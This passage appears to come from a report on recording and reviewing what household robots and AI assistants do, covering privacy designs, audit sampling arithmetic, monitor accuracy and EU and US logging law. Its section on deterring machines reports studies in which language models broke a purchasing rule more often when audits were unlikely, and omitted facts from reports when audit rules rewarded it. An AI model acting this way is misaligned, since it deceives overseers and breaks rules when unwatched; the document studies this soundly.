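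**Blurring** faces and altering voices hides who was involved. This gives little protection to someone who lives alone, because anyone who knows whose kitchen it is can guess who the blurred woman is. It helps more when several people are present. The daughter might see someone behind her mother giving the robot an order, but be unable to tell whether it was the carer or the grandson. A robot could send out only the blurred copy and keep the original locked at home, though someone might steal the original.

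**Encryption** preserves the full recording but lets only people with the key view it. An investigator could receive keys to just a few minutes. But if the only key is on the mother's phone and she forgets the passcode, the recording is lost. If the relative who hurt her holds the only key, that relative decides whether anyone else can see the recording. A provider without a key also can't compare recordings across homes to notice that one operator handles residents roughly in many of them.

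**Limiting retention** can erase the evidence of harms that people notice late. Suppose a robot deletes its video after three days and a relative visits every Sunday evening. If injuries are equally likely on any day, the robot will have deleted the video of about four in seven before the relative arrives. Keeping video for eight days would cover every injury that the relative notices on the next visit, but not mistreatment that becomes apparent only over months. A complaint could suspend deletion, but only if someone complains before the video is deleted.

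The provider should keep the list of people who have opened the recordings much longer than the recordings, because the list contains information mostly about the provider's staff, not the residents. Ring had no such list, so deleting the bedroom videos sooner would have given its employees less to watch but would not have shown who had watched them.

**Showing when sensing is on** doesn't deprive an investigator of any evidence. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend announcing changes with both light and speech, so that people with poor sight or hearing can follow, and adding a one-touch pause. The pause creates a gap in the evidence, and anyone who meant to use the robot to hurt the mother could press it first. The robot should therefore log the pause and keep its arms still until recording resumes. If stopping the arms is impractical, the robot could at least keep recording its joint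 positions and grip force, which contain no pictures or speech.

Designers should adopt indicators, access lists and encryption with a well-chosen keyholder before measures that destroy evidence, because the first three protect residents while leaving most of the evidence intact. Bedrooms and bathrooms are a reasonable exception, since many residents would rather have a bruise go unexplained than have a video of themselves undressed, and they are entitled to make that choice.

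### Assistants that the provider cannot read

A private assistant raises the same conflict in a simpler form, because most of its record is text. In an ordinary cloud service, the provider's computers process readable conversations, so OpenAI could flag messages about suicide and violence, and courts can order it to disclose them. A provider can instead design an assistant so that its own staff cannot read users' conversations.

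The simplest way is to run the model on the resident's own computer or phone. No conversation has to leave the device, and anyone can identify the model by hashing its file. Researchers with the same file can test how the model tends to behave, but those tests would not show what it told one person on a particular night. If the resident deletes the conversation, there may be no other copy.

End-to-end encryption protects messages between two people by letting only their own devices decrypt them. It is harder to apply to an AI assistant, because the model is one of the two parties and needs the decrypted message to answer. If the model runs on the provider's ordinary servers, the provider can read the message there. Encryption with a key that only the resident holds can still protect the saved history.

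Sealed cloud processing tries to close this gap. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for a phone. It works roughly as follows:

1. Apple publishes the software that its servers run and enters the software's hash in a public transparency log.
2. Each server's hardware measures the software that has started on it and signs the result.
3. The phone checks that this measurement appears in the public log. If it does, the phone encrypts the request so that only approved servers can read it.
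4. The server answers and then deletes the request. Its software includes no tool that would let Apple's staff log in and look.

Google and Meta have announced systems based on similar ideas. An outsider can verify which software handled a request and study that software for hidden ways to copy data. This is much stronger than a privacy policy, but it depends on the hardware being sound and on somebody examining the code.

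When an AI assistant runs on a sealed server, an inspector can confirm which program answered a user but not what it said. Thongbue Wongbandue's family found messages on his phone in which a Meta chatbot gave him a street address and invited him there. If that chatbot had run on a sealed server and he had deleted the messages, nobody could have recovered the invitation.

| Design | Who can read a conversation | What outsiders can verify | Where evidence may remain |
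|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud service | Resident and provider | Little without the provider's help | Provider's servers, resident's account |
| Model on the resident's device | Anyone who can unlock the device | Which model file is installed | That device |
| History encrypted with the resident's key | Keyholder, plus the provider while the model answers | How the app encrypts, if its code is public | Encrypted copy |
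| Sealed cloud processing | Resident | Which software the server ran | Resident's device, if it saved the conversation |

A sealed assistant could still include a detector that responds to suicidal messages by showing a crisis line or, if the resident had agreed beforehand, alerting a relative. Inspectors could confirm that the detector was part of the software and test it on invented conversations, but they could not count how many real suicidal messages it had missed.

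### Finding patterns without reading conversations

Aggregate analysis finds patterns across many conversations without showing any of them to a person. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. An AI model summarizes each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio drops groups that come from too few people, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see the remaining groups and their sizes.

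Looking for patterns across many conversations can reveal misuse that no single conversation would. Anthropic reported that it had used Clio to find a network of accounts producing search engine spam with similarly worded requests, each of which looked harmless by itself. A provider of household assistants might similarly find that hundreds of residents had received the same wrong advice about a medicine.

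Anthropic has since used the method to gather data for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude at work that began in February 2025. In June 2025 the company used it to study emotional conversations and found that people sought support, advice or companionship in 2.9 percent of the conversations it examined. The company could track whether users' language became more positive as they talked, but not what happened to them afterward.

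The protection against identifying people also hides rare harms. Suppose an analysis drops every group with fewer than 100 users. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer to 40 of its million users, those 40 will either be left out or end up in a larger group with a harmless title such as "questions about medication". Lowering the limit to 20 could reveal the pattern, but would make it easier to work out who was in the group. Anyone investigating harm to one resident would still need that person's conversation.

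Clio also requires conversations that the provider's computers can read, so it would not work on a sealed or local assistant without changes. The provider could run the analysis on sealed servers and release only totals with a little random noise, which hides whether any one person is included. Google described a system of this kind in 2025 and tried it on data from Recorder, its transcription app. With such a system, outsiders could verify which analysis program had run. But the provider would still choose what the program measured, and the totals might not show a harm that nobody had thought to look for.

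## How many records must be reviewed, and how many alarms will be false?

Totals across many homes are not enough, so someone also has to review individual records. How many depends on how rare the misbehavior is. Suppose a provider has 10,000 robots in homes, and serious misbehavior, such as bruising a resident's arm, happens on one robot-day (one robot's record for one day) in 5,000. That makes two cases a day, or 730 a year. The rate is invented, because nobody has measured the real one.

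### Choosing days at random

The simplest method is to pick robot-days at random and have a person examine each one. If misbehavior occurs on a fraction *p* of days, the chance that *n* randomly chosen days are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, that figure has to fall to 0.05:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 1/5,000, *n* is about 15,000. A team that reviews 100 robot-days every day would need 150 days to review that many. By then the robots would have misbehaved about 300 times, and the team would have seen three of those cases on average.

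The formula assumes that reviewers recognize misbehavior whenever they see it, which is optimistic given how often readers in the Hearsay experiments missed altered logs. If reviewers recognize only half of the cases they see, they need to review 30,000 robot-days of records.

The same formula shows how little a provider can conclude when reviews find no cases. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Solving for *p* gives the rule of three: if *n* reviews find no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. A provider that finds no cases in 3,000 robot-days can rule out rates above one in 1,000, but a rate just below that would still mean almost ten cases a day. At the rate assumed here, 3,000 reviews have a 55 percent chance of finding nothing.

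One household can learn even less by itself. The chance of a case occurring in a given year is only about 7 percent, and a family would have to watch for 41 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one. Even a robot that causes an average of three serious incidents a year could go a year without any, so a neighbor's good experience is weak evidence that a robot is safe.

### Having software check every day

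Software could check all 10,000 robot-days and pass the suspicious ones to a person. Suppose it catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary robot-days. Each day it would flag, on average, 1.8 of the two real cases and about 100 of the 9,998 ordinary robot-days. Reviewers would therefore look through private records from about 57 robot-days for each real case they found.

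*Methods for the Real-World Evaluation of Fall Detection Technology* defines precision as the proportion of alarms that are real. Here it is under 2 percent, although the software classifies 99 percent of all days correctly. Precision is low because of the base rate, which is how common the misbehavior is. Ordinary days outnumber bad ones by 4,999 to one, so even a small error rate on ordinary days produces most of the alarms.

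A second, narrower check can remove many of the false alarms. It might examine only the flagged minutes, comparing the robot's grip force with the camera image. Suppose it keeps 90 percent of the real cases it receives and 5 percent of the false alarms:

| Method | Real cases sent to a person each day | Ordinary days sent | Days opened for each real case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random reviews | 0.02 | 99.98 | 5,000 |
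| One automated check | 1.8 | 100 | 57 |
| Two automated checks | 1.62 | 5 | 4 |

The second check spares about 95 households a day from having a stranger look at their records. But it also discards some real cases, raising the number missed in a year from 73 to about 139. The telecare deaths are a reason to treat missed alarms as serious.

These figures also assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same faulty vision software, both may miss the same injury, so the second check should use different evidence where possible.

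*HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-stage monitor meant to stop a household robot before it does harm. A small, fast model labels the camera footage green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot, and a yellow label triggers a larger model to examine the scene. In tests, 49 percent of the combined system's warnings came between the first visible sign of danger and the impact, compared with 34 percent for the small model alone.

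### How accurate home monitors are

The assumed false-alarm rate of 1 percent is optimistic compared with published tests. *SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI models could identify abnormal events, such as an older person falling, in 1,203 home-camera clips from YouTube. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, given a few examples, caught 66 percent of the abnormal clips, and 87 percent of its alarms were correct.

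That precision depended on the mix of clips, more than half of which were abnormal. The published scores imply that the model wrongly flagged 12 percent of the normal clips. If only one clip in 5,000 were abnormal, about one alarm in 900 would be real at the same error rates. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given no examples, caught more of the abnormal clips, 81 percent, but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the normal ones. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better.

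Pu and colleagues tested more recent models, which also tended to raise alarms too readily. Claude Opus 4.1 flagged 94 percent of 438 videos of robots in hazardous household situations, but in 67 percent of the videos it warned before any danger was visible. GPT-5.1 flagged 75 percent and warned too early in 38 percent. Every video was simulated or AI-generated and contained a hazard, so the test cannot show how often these models would raise an alarm in everyday use.

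Farooq (2026) found in *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* that general-purpose models could help give early warning of failures in robot navigation. The best setup depended on whether the priority was a correct assessment, a reliable measure of confidence or a timely alarm.

Google already sells a monitor of this general kind. *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* explains that AI descriptions can replace a label such as "animal detected" with a description of a dog barking and digging in the garden. When 9to5Google tried the feature, the system started calling a leaf blower a rake partway through. The same article reports that in a test by The Verge, the system called a shotgun a "garden tool" and did not name a knife. These examples give no error rate, but an investigator searching the descriptions for "gun" would have missed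 the shotgun. Sharma (2026), in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts*, describes a later update, released in November, that adds sounds such as breaking glass to the descriptions and aims to reduce false alerts on some cameras.

Fall detectors have been tested for longer on people going about their lives. *Validation of accuracy of SVM-based fall detection system* reports a trial of a wearable detector with nine care-home residents. In 214 hours it detected the only fall and raised ten false alarms, so one alarm in 11 was real. Five young adults had worn the sensors for almost 29 hours with no false alarms, which shows that a trial on healthy volunteers can be misleading.

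In *Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones*, three people carried a phone at home for two to seven days, and none of them fell. At a setting meant to catch 90 percent of falls, the fall detector raised an average of 1.0, 4.6 and 1.1 false alarms a day for the three people.

A detector that makes many decisions an hour can also sound more accurate than it is. *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning* gives the example of a detector that correctly dismisses 95.5 percent of harmless movements but still raises more than five false alarms an hour. The study's most promising method caught over 80 percent of real falls, with about one false alarm every two hours.

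Yet the evidence is thin. *Real-World Accuracy of Wearable Activity Trackers for Detecting Medical Conditions* found only two studies of falls to combine. On average, the trackers in those studies caught 82 percent of falls and correctly dismissed 63 percent of other events, but the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 100 percent. Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, write that detectors trained on stored data perform notably worse on live data.

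A false-alarm rate of 1 percent of days means one false alarm per home about every 100 days. The care-home detector raised about one per day of wear, roughly 100 times as many. At that rate, software monitoring 10,000 robots would flag most homes every day, and reviewers would again have to open most of the records. A monitor that can read a robot's joint positions and grip force has better information than a sensor worn on the waist, so it may raise fewer false alarms, but none of these tests measured such a monitor.

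### When the calculations fail

The review formula treats every robot-day as an independent draw from an unchanging pool, but each software update changes the pool. If the provider releases an update every month, a team doing 100 reviews a day will examine about 3,000 robot-days of each version, too few to rule out a rate five times as high as the one assumed here. The provider could review far more robot-days just after each update.

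Misbehavior can also cluster in a few homes. If the same two robots misbehaved every day, the average would still be one robot-day in 5,000, but a provider that reviewed the same 100 robots every day would have a 98 percent chance of never reviewing either one. Drawing a new random sample each day avoids this problem.

False alarms cluster too. In September 2026, Google Home users reported getting a flood of motion alerts while they were at home (McNeal, 2026, *Google Home error warns users of movement even when they're at home*). The problem seemed to resolve itself. A review team staffed for 102 alarms a day could not handle 5,000, and the two real cases that day would probably go unread.

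Random sampling is wasteful when the trigger is rare. Suppose a robot hurts someone only when two people give it conflicting orders. This happens on one day in 1,000, and the robot hurts someone on one in five of those days, so the overall rate is again one in 5,000. If the team can identify those days from the log, it needs to review only 14 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing a case, instead of 15,000 random days. Remote-operator sessions and physical contact with a resident are sensible first targets. But a provider can target only the triggers it has thought of, so it should keep some reviews random.

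The calculations fail if the robot or its operator behaves well only on days that someone will review. Choosing the days afterward, once an outside party holds the hashes of the records, solves this because neither the robot nor the operator can know at any given hour whether anyone will examine it.

### Random checks as a deterrent

Reviews can find misbehavior, and the prospect of one may also prevent it. Economists and mathematicians study this with inspection games, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who would gain by breaking a rule. That person cheats if the inspector never checks and complies if the inspector always checks, but constant checks that find nothing begin to look like a waste of money. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which the players choose at random with certain probabilities.

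Suppose hiding an injury saves a provider $2,000 and getting caught costs it $100,000. Hiding injuries pays if the chance of getting caught is below 2 percent. An independent inspector who reviewed 1 percent of robot-days would not deter this provider, but one who reviewed 3 percent would, if the inspector recognized the injuries and the provider could not keep them out of the log.

Raising the penalty seems to take less effort than doing more reviews, but it also weakens the inspector's reason to look, because most checks then find nothing, as Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. One solution is for the inspector to commit in advance to a schedule of random checks. *Audit Games* (2013) models a hospital that does this to protect patients' records from its own employees, a situation much like Ring's. The hospital can publish its method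 for choosing which record accesses to audit, as long as the choices stay unpredictable.

The inspected party should not be able to tell when the checks have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyzes a game in which an inspector has a fixed number of visits to make over a longer period, and the other party can count them. If the inspector commits to the right random plan, the other party obeys the rules while visits remain. A provider that knew it would get 12 inspections a year, and had already had 12 by September, could break the rules until January without being inspected. Deciding at random each day whether to inspect removes that safe period.

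Deterrence should work reasonably well on a provider, which can compare costs, and on an employee tempted to watch bedroom videos. It cannot prevent an honest mistake, though it may encourage a company to fix known faults. The quality of each check matters as well as its frequency. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 safeguards and notices 80 percent of the faults in those 8. The auditor has a 32 percent chance of catching any particular fault in one audit, and a 69 percent chance over three.

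### Whether a machine can be deterred

The threat of review won't stop a robot from mistaking a wrist for a mug, because the robot isn't weighing risks when it makes that mistake. An AI model whose instructions mention audits may respond to them, but not always as the person who wrote the instructions hoped. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) asked 12 language models to recommend a supplier for a company. A regulation required certified suppliers, which cost nearly twice as much as the others.

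Gemini 3 Flash always complied when the instructions gave the rule without mentioning a penalty. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34 percent of the time. With a likely audit and a $7,200 fine, it always complied again. Five of the other models complied every time, with or without the small fine. Each figure comes from at most 25 attempts, and the company, not the model, would have paid the fine. Still, the result is a reason not to tell a household assistant that its owner rarely checks.

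The study is more encouraging about detection. In 96 percent of 6,743 violations, the model mentioned the regulation in its stated reasoning before recommending an uncertified supplier. A reviewer who searched that reasoning for the regulation would have found most of the violations, at least among these purchasing agents.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether language models would report truthfully under different audit rules. When given the expected payoff of each possible report, the models nearly always chose the one with the highest payoff, even if it left things out. They chose the truthful report much less often when they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule. Audits may therefore be an unreliable deterrent when they depend on a model's own calculations.

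The study also tested a remedy in a calculation with 600 artificial cases. When the chance of an audit depended on what a report contained, leaving things out was often the best choice. Making 10 percent of audits independent of the report made honesty the best choice in 98.4 percent of cases. Similarly, a provider that reviewed only the days on which a robot's log showed a problem would reward the robot for recording fewer problems, and some random reviews would reduce that reward.

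Review can also change a machine's behavior through training. Agarwal and colleagues trained one small model to write code and another to check it, adjusting the rewards for both as the models learned. This cut the rate of confidently wrong code by as much as 52 percent. A robot maker could likewise use the misbehavior that reviewers find to train the next version of its software. But if it trains only against the cases reviewers caught, the misbehavior they missed might continue, and the next round of reviews would then make the robots seem better behaved than they are. The maker should keep some kinds of checks out of training and use them to measure whether the robots have improved.

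## What does the law require to be recorded and disclosed?

A reviewer can examine a robot's record only if someone has kept it and has to hand it over. In the European Union (EU), several laws deal with one or both of these duties, and they take effect on different dates. Suppose the daughter in the earlier example lives in Germany, buys a newly made humanoid in February 2027 and finds the bruise on her mother's arm on March 10. CMS's *Physical AI*, a law firm's overview of robot law, gives most of the dates that decide which rules apply:

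| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | Data Act: users' right to data from connected products |
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reports of exploited security flaws |
| September 12, 2026 | Data Act: duty to design new products for data access |
| December 9, 2026 | New Product Liability Directive |
| January 20, 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
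| December 11, 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| August 2, 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, and the deadline for equivalent machinery rules |

Although the AI Act's logging duties will take effect too late to apply to this injury, and might not have covered the robot anyway, they are still worth following.

### The AI Act and the private user

The AI Act requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk. In Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the current text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep those logs for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of a deployer. An authority can demand the provider's logs if it gives reasons.

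Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists specific fields only for certain biometric systems. A provider could therefore argue that a log complies even if it omits a robot's grip force.

A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A care home is therefore a deployer and would have to monitor a high-risk robot, keep its logs and report serious incidents. The daughter would have none of these duties because she is not a deployer.

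The exemption is sensible because few families could run a compliance program, but it can leave no one required to keep the robot's log. The provider has to keep only the logs under its control. If the robot stores its log inside the house, as many residents would prefer, the provider may not control it, and the daughter has no duty to keep it. Zhang saw a similar problem with AI agents on personal computers, but concluded that the user becomes the provider, deployer and overseer. At least the deployer role doesn't apply, because the Act's definition excludes people who use an agent privately.

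*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on where and how people use it, not on its technical design. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, points out that working near people does not by itself make a robot high-risk. A system can be classified as high-risk in two ways.

An AI system can count as high-risk under the EU AI Act if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses such as law enforcement. The list doesn't include washing dishes, but it does include emotion recognition, so a companion robot that infers a resident's mood from her face might qualify.

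The other route is through product law, which applies if the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, or is such a product itself, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Software that detects a person and stops the robot's arm is clearly a safety component. Under the amended Act, software used only for convenience does not count unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Software that plans how to load a dishwasher might therefore count if an error could make the arm hit someone.

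### Machinery gets its own rules

Before July 27, 2026, a robot with AI in its safety system could have faced both the AI Act's full requirements and those of machinery law. On that date, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's logging articles do not apply directly to products in Section B.

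Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. The new rules must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 12, and its articles on quality management, providers' logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the instructions to the Commission.

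That list omits Article 26, so even after August 2028, a care home using a high-risk robot that counts as machinery may have no equivalent duty to keep the robot's logs. Most bruises would not be reported to the authorities as serious incidents either, because under the AI Act an injury counts as one only if it involves death or serious harm to health.

*Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organization concerned with occupational risks, says the aim is to reorganize the duties without removing them. It adds that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

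### A vacuum, a humanoid and one exclusion

The Machinery Regulation may not cover the daughter's robot. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the regulation generally covers robots as machinery, without using the word "robot", but excludes certain household appliances.

Article 2 of the European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes "household appliances intended for domestic use", other than electrically operated furniture, if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment applies to them. A robot vacuum with Wi-Fi fits this description well. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) lists domestic cleaning devices among the robots affected by a set of laws that includes the Machinery Regulation, but the exclusion suggests that this regulation will not apply to most robot vacuums.

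The humanoid is harder to classify, because the regulation does not define "household appliance". The law firm SKW Schwarz says the law classifies humanoids by function, not appearance. A provider could argue that a machine sold to wash dishes and fold towels in homes is an appliance. An authority could reply that the exclusion was not meant for a walking machine with arms that can take on new chores and lift heavy loads. The provider's argument would be weaker if it also sold the same model to care homes or factories.

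If the humanoid is an appliance, the Machinery Regulation does not require it to log anything. Its AI could still be high-risk under the AI Act through another product law, such as the one on radio equipment, but the amended Act does not count outside assessments that a product needs only because of risks such as radio interference. The humanoid could then be exempt from the high-risk logging duty, even though it has the most direct access to a resident's body of any robot in the home.

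### Two logs that the family cannot see

If the humanoid does count as machinery, section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the regulation requires two kinds of record.

The first requirement covers changes to the robot. The robot must be able to log interventions and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and the log must remain available for five years after each upload. Section 1.1.9 also requires the robot to collect evidence of any change to its software, legitimate or not, and to identify the software it needs to operate safely. These records could show that an update on March 8 changed the arm's speed limit. They probably would not show that a remote operator connected at 2:31 on the day of the injury, because steering an arm does not change the software.

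The second record is required only for autonomous machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic". Such a machine must be able to record data about the safety decisions of its software-based safety systems and keep the data for one year. If the safety software decided at 2:33 that the hand was not touching a person, the record should include that decision. But a provider might argue that the duty does not apply to an AI model that stops learning before sale, because the model does not evolve.

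The regulation requires both records "exclusively" so that the maker can show a national authority, after a reasoned request, that the robot meets the safety requirements. The daughter can complain to the authority, which may then request the records. Section 1.2.1 gives her no right to see either record and does not mention courts.

On November 5, 2026, a Commission expert group endorsed draft guidance on the five-year log, according to the *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* by IBF Solutions, which sells product-safety software. Drafts on AI safety functions did not yet have full approval in October, so makers have little official help with the one-year record, and the guidance will not be binding.

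The authorities may also know little about accidents in homes. The European Commission can use accident data to decide which types of machinery need stricter assessment. According to *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the Commission's current study concentrates on workplaces. The Commission tried to add accidents outside work from the European Injury Database, but the data had an incompatible structure.

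### Standards for logging

A law that requires "logs" leaves engineers to decide what to record and in what format. Two standards should help them. The international standard ISO/IEC 24970 describes common logging capabilities and a model for the information in a log, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, contains requirements and guidance for organizations that sell AI systems or put them into service.

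*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and the European standard was out for formal comment. The European standards bodies plan to publish their version of ISO/IEC 24970 on June 14, 2027, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* gives May 30, 2027 as the publication date for the European standard. Both dates fall after the daughter's purchase.

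The standards could also matter for robots that count as machinery. Until machinery law has its own AI standards, a maker can follow those officially recognized under the AI Act, and authorities will presume that the robot's high-risk AI meets the corresponding machinery requirements. Neither standard is specific to homes.

### The owner's data and the mother's data

The Data Act is more useful to the daughter because it gives rights to the user of a connected product, and CMS treats a connected robot as one. The user is whoever owns, rents or leases the product, so the daughter could request the data that its use generates or have it sent to an engineer of her choice. She could get this data directly, unlike the records that machinery law reserves for authorities.

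The right covers only data that the provider has or can easily obtain, so it does not require robots to record anything extra. It also covers raw readings more clearly than conclusions drawn from them. The daughter has a good claim to the readings from the hand's force sensor, but the provider might refuse to give her the entry in which the vision software identified her mother's wrist as a mug, because that identification is an inference. The Act also exempts most very small manufacturers, which could include a robot startup.

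Her mother may not be a user under the Data Act, but she has rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. She can ask the provider for a copy of the personal data it holds about her, including video, and the provider normally has a month to respond. If she cannot make the request herself, anyone who makes it for her needs the authority to do so. If the daughter requests data about her mother under the Data Act, the provider also needs a valid reason under the GDPR to release it.

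The GDPR does not apply to a person's purely personal or household activities, so the daughter can look through the robot's videos of family life without taking on a company's legal duties. For the same reason, her mother probably could not use the GDPR to demand a copy from her, or from a grandson who had used the robot to film someone. He may still be punished under other laws, as the conviction of the husband in Taiwan shows.

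The exemption protects the family but not the provider. In 2014 the EU's highest court held that it did not cover a home security camera filming a public street, because that was not a purely household activity. A care home cannot use the exemption, so a resident there can ask both the home and the provider for data. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a family that films a paid carer for a whole shift.

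### Evidence after an injury

After a humanoid robot kicked a small child at a demonstration, *When a Robot Kicks a Child* (Nisevic and Ge, 2026) argued that the public debate should have started with why the robot was capable of hurting a child, rather than who should pay. That means asking whether the robot perceived its surroundings adequately, whether its safety limits were right, and whether anyone was meaningfully in control. The mother's lawyer would have the same questions, and the new Product Liability Directive offers some help when the answers are on the provider's servers.

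The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software and AI as products. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Once the person has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. EU countries have to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date.

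A court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence. Osborne Clarke lists other grounds for a presumption, including a breach of mandatory safety rules and an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. A court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

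If the provider has the readings from 2:33 and refuses to produce them, the mother's position is strong. If the robot never recorded its grip, the provider has nothing to withhold, and she must rely on another presumption. She would still have to show that a defect was likely to use the presumption based on complexity. Her lawyer could argue that a missing safety log was itself a breach of mandatory rules. The provider would reply that the logging rule exists to help authorities and would not have prevented a bruise.

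Records may also disappear before a case begins. The directive gives people three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. If her mother learned all this on the day of the injury, she could sue until March 2030, but the provider could delete the safety-decision data in March 2028. Even under the AI Act, the six-month retention period would have ended in September 2027.

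If a remote operator carelessly squeezed the mother's arm while the robot worked as designed, the robot may not have been defective, and her family would probably need to sue for negligence instead. *New product liability in the Age of AI* (de Boiscuille, 2026) argues that the directive is only partly suited to the problems of digital evidence.

Separate consumer rules require companies to disclose some information even without a lawsuit. The General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to monitor the safety of consumer products and to notify authorities of accidents that cause death or serious harm. According to the law firm DLA Piper, a company may also have to tell consumers before a sale about a robot's safety limitations, including risks to children and bystanders. Neither duty entitles a family to a record of what the robot did on a particular day.

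### Break-ins and security logs

The Cyber Resilience Act covers most connected products, including vacuums that machinery law does not cover. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any security flaw that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. They must also inform affected users.

These rules would have required Ecovacs to report the takeovers of its vacuums once it knew intruders were exploiting a flaw. They would not have required it to report the researchers' earlier warnings unless it knew attackers were already using the flaws. They also don't require a company to report a well-meaning owner's discovery that he can see through other people's cameras.

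From December 2027, the Act will also require products to record security-relevant internal activity, including access to data and functions, where the maker's risk assessment shows a need. This could produce the list of camera users that Ring lacked. But the Act also requires makers to let the user opt out, so a relative who controls the account may be able to switch off the record of his own access.

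### The United States and China

The United States appears to have no general federal law that requires a household robot to keep a log. A company must report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Fifty similar bruises could trigger this duty even if one might not, so the duty depends partly on whether the company connects the complaints.

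Once someone sues, each side can use discovery to demand relevant documents and data from the other. A company that expects a lawsuit must also take reasonable steps to preserve evidence, and a court can penalize it if it doesn't. That duty usually begins too late to save a recording that the robot overwrote within minutes. The daughter could protect whatever remains by promptly writing to the provider to describe the injury and ask it to keep the logs.

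Privacy laws add rights that vary by state. CLM, an association for people who handle insurance claims and lawsuits, counts about 20 state privacy frameworks. It says lawmakers didn't anticipate a robot that continually watches a home, or guests who never agreed to its presence, when they wrote any of them.

New York and California have laws on companion chatbots. Both require operators to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least in some circumstances, to tell users that they are not talking to a human. California's law took effect in January 2026, and from July 2027 it will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. These reports could show whether a company's referrals rise or fall, but they must not identify users, and the reporting requirement gives a bereaved family no right to a transcript. The California law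 excludes simple voice-activated speakers that do not sustain a relationship with the user.

China's accident law is not yet fully equipped to assign fault when a person and an algorithm jointly control a robot. Nisevic and Ge attribute most of the recent growth in humanoid installations to China.

### Where the duties stop

| Law | Who must record or report | Who may ask | What falls through |
|---|---|---|---|
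| AI Act | Providers and professional users of high-risk systems, for logs they control | Authorities | Most home robots, private users and logs stored only at home |
| Machinery Regulation | Makers, by building in logs of software changes and some safety decisions | National authorities | Household appliances, and probably operator sessions |
| Data Act | Nobody has to record more than they already do | The owner or renter | Unrecorded events, inferred data and residents who are not users |
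| GDPR | Companies must supply personal data they hold | The person the data describes | Recordings that relatives make for household purposes |
| Product Liability Directive | Nobody has to create a log | An injured person, through a court | Deleted records and harm without a defect |
| General Product Safety Regulation | Makers report serious accidents | Authorities | Minor injuries and accidents the maker never hears about |
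| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers report exploited flaws and, from December 2027, build in security logs | Authorities receive the reports, and affected users receive warnings | Mistakes by the robot and logs the user switches off |
| US product-safety law | Companies report serious hazards | The federal safety agency | Isolated minor injuries |
| US discovery | Companies preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit | The other side in the lawsuit | Anything the robot had already overwritten |
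| California's chatbot law | Operators report crisis referrals from July 2027 | The state | Individual conversations and simple voice assistants |

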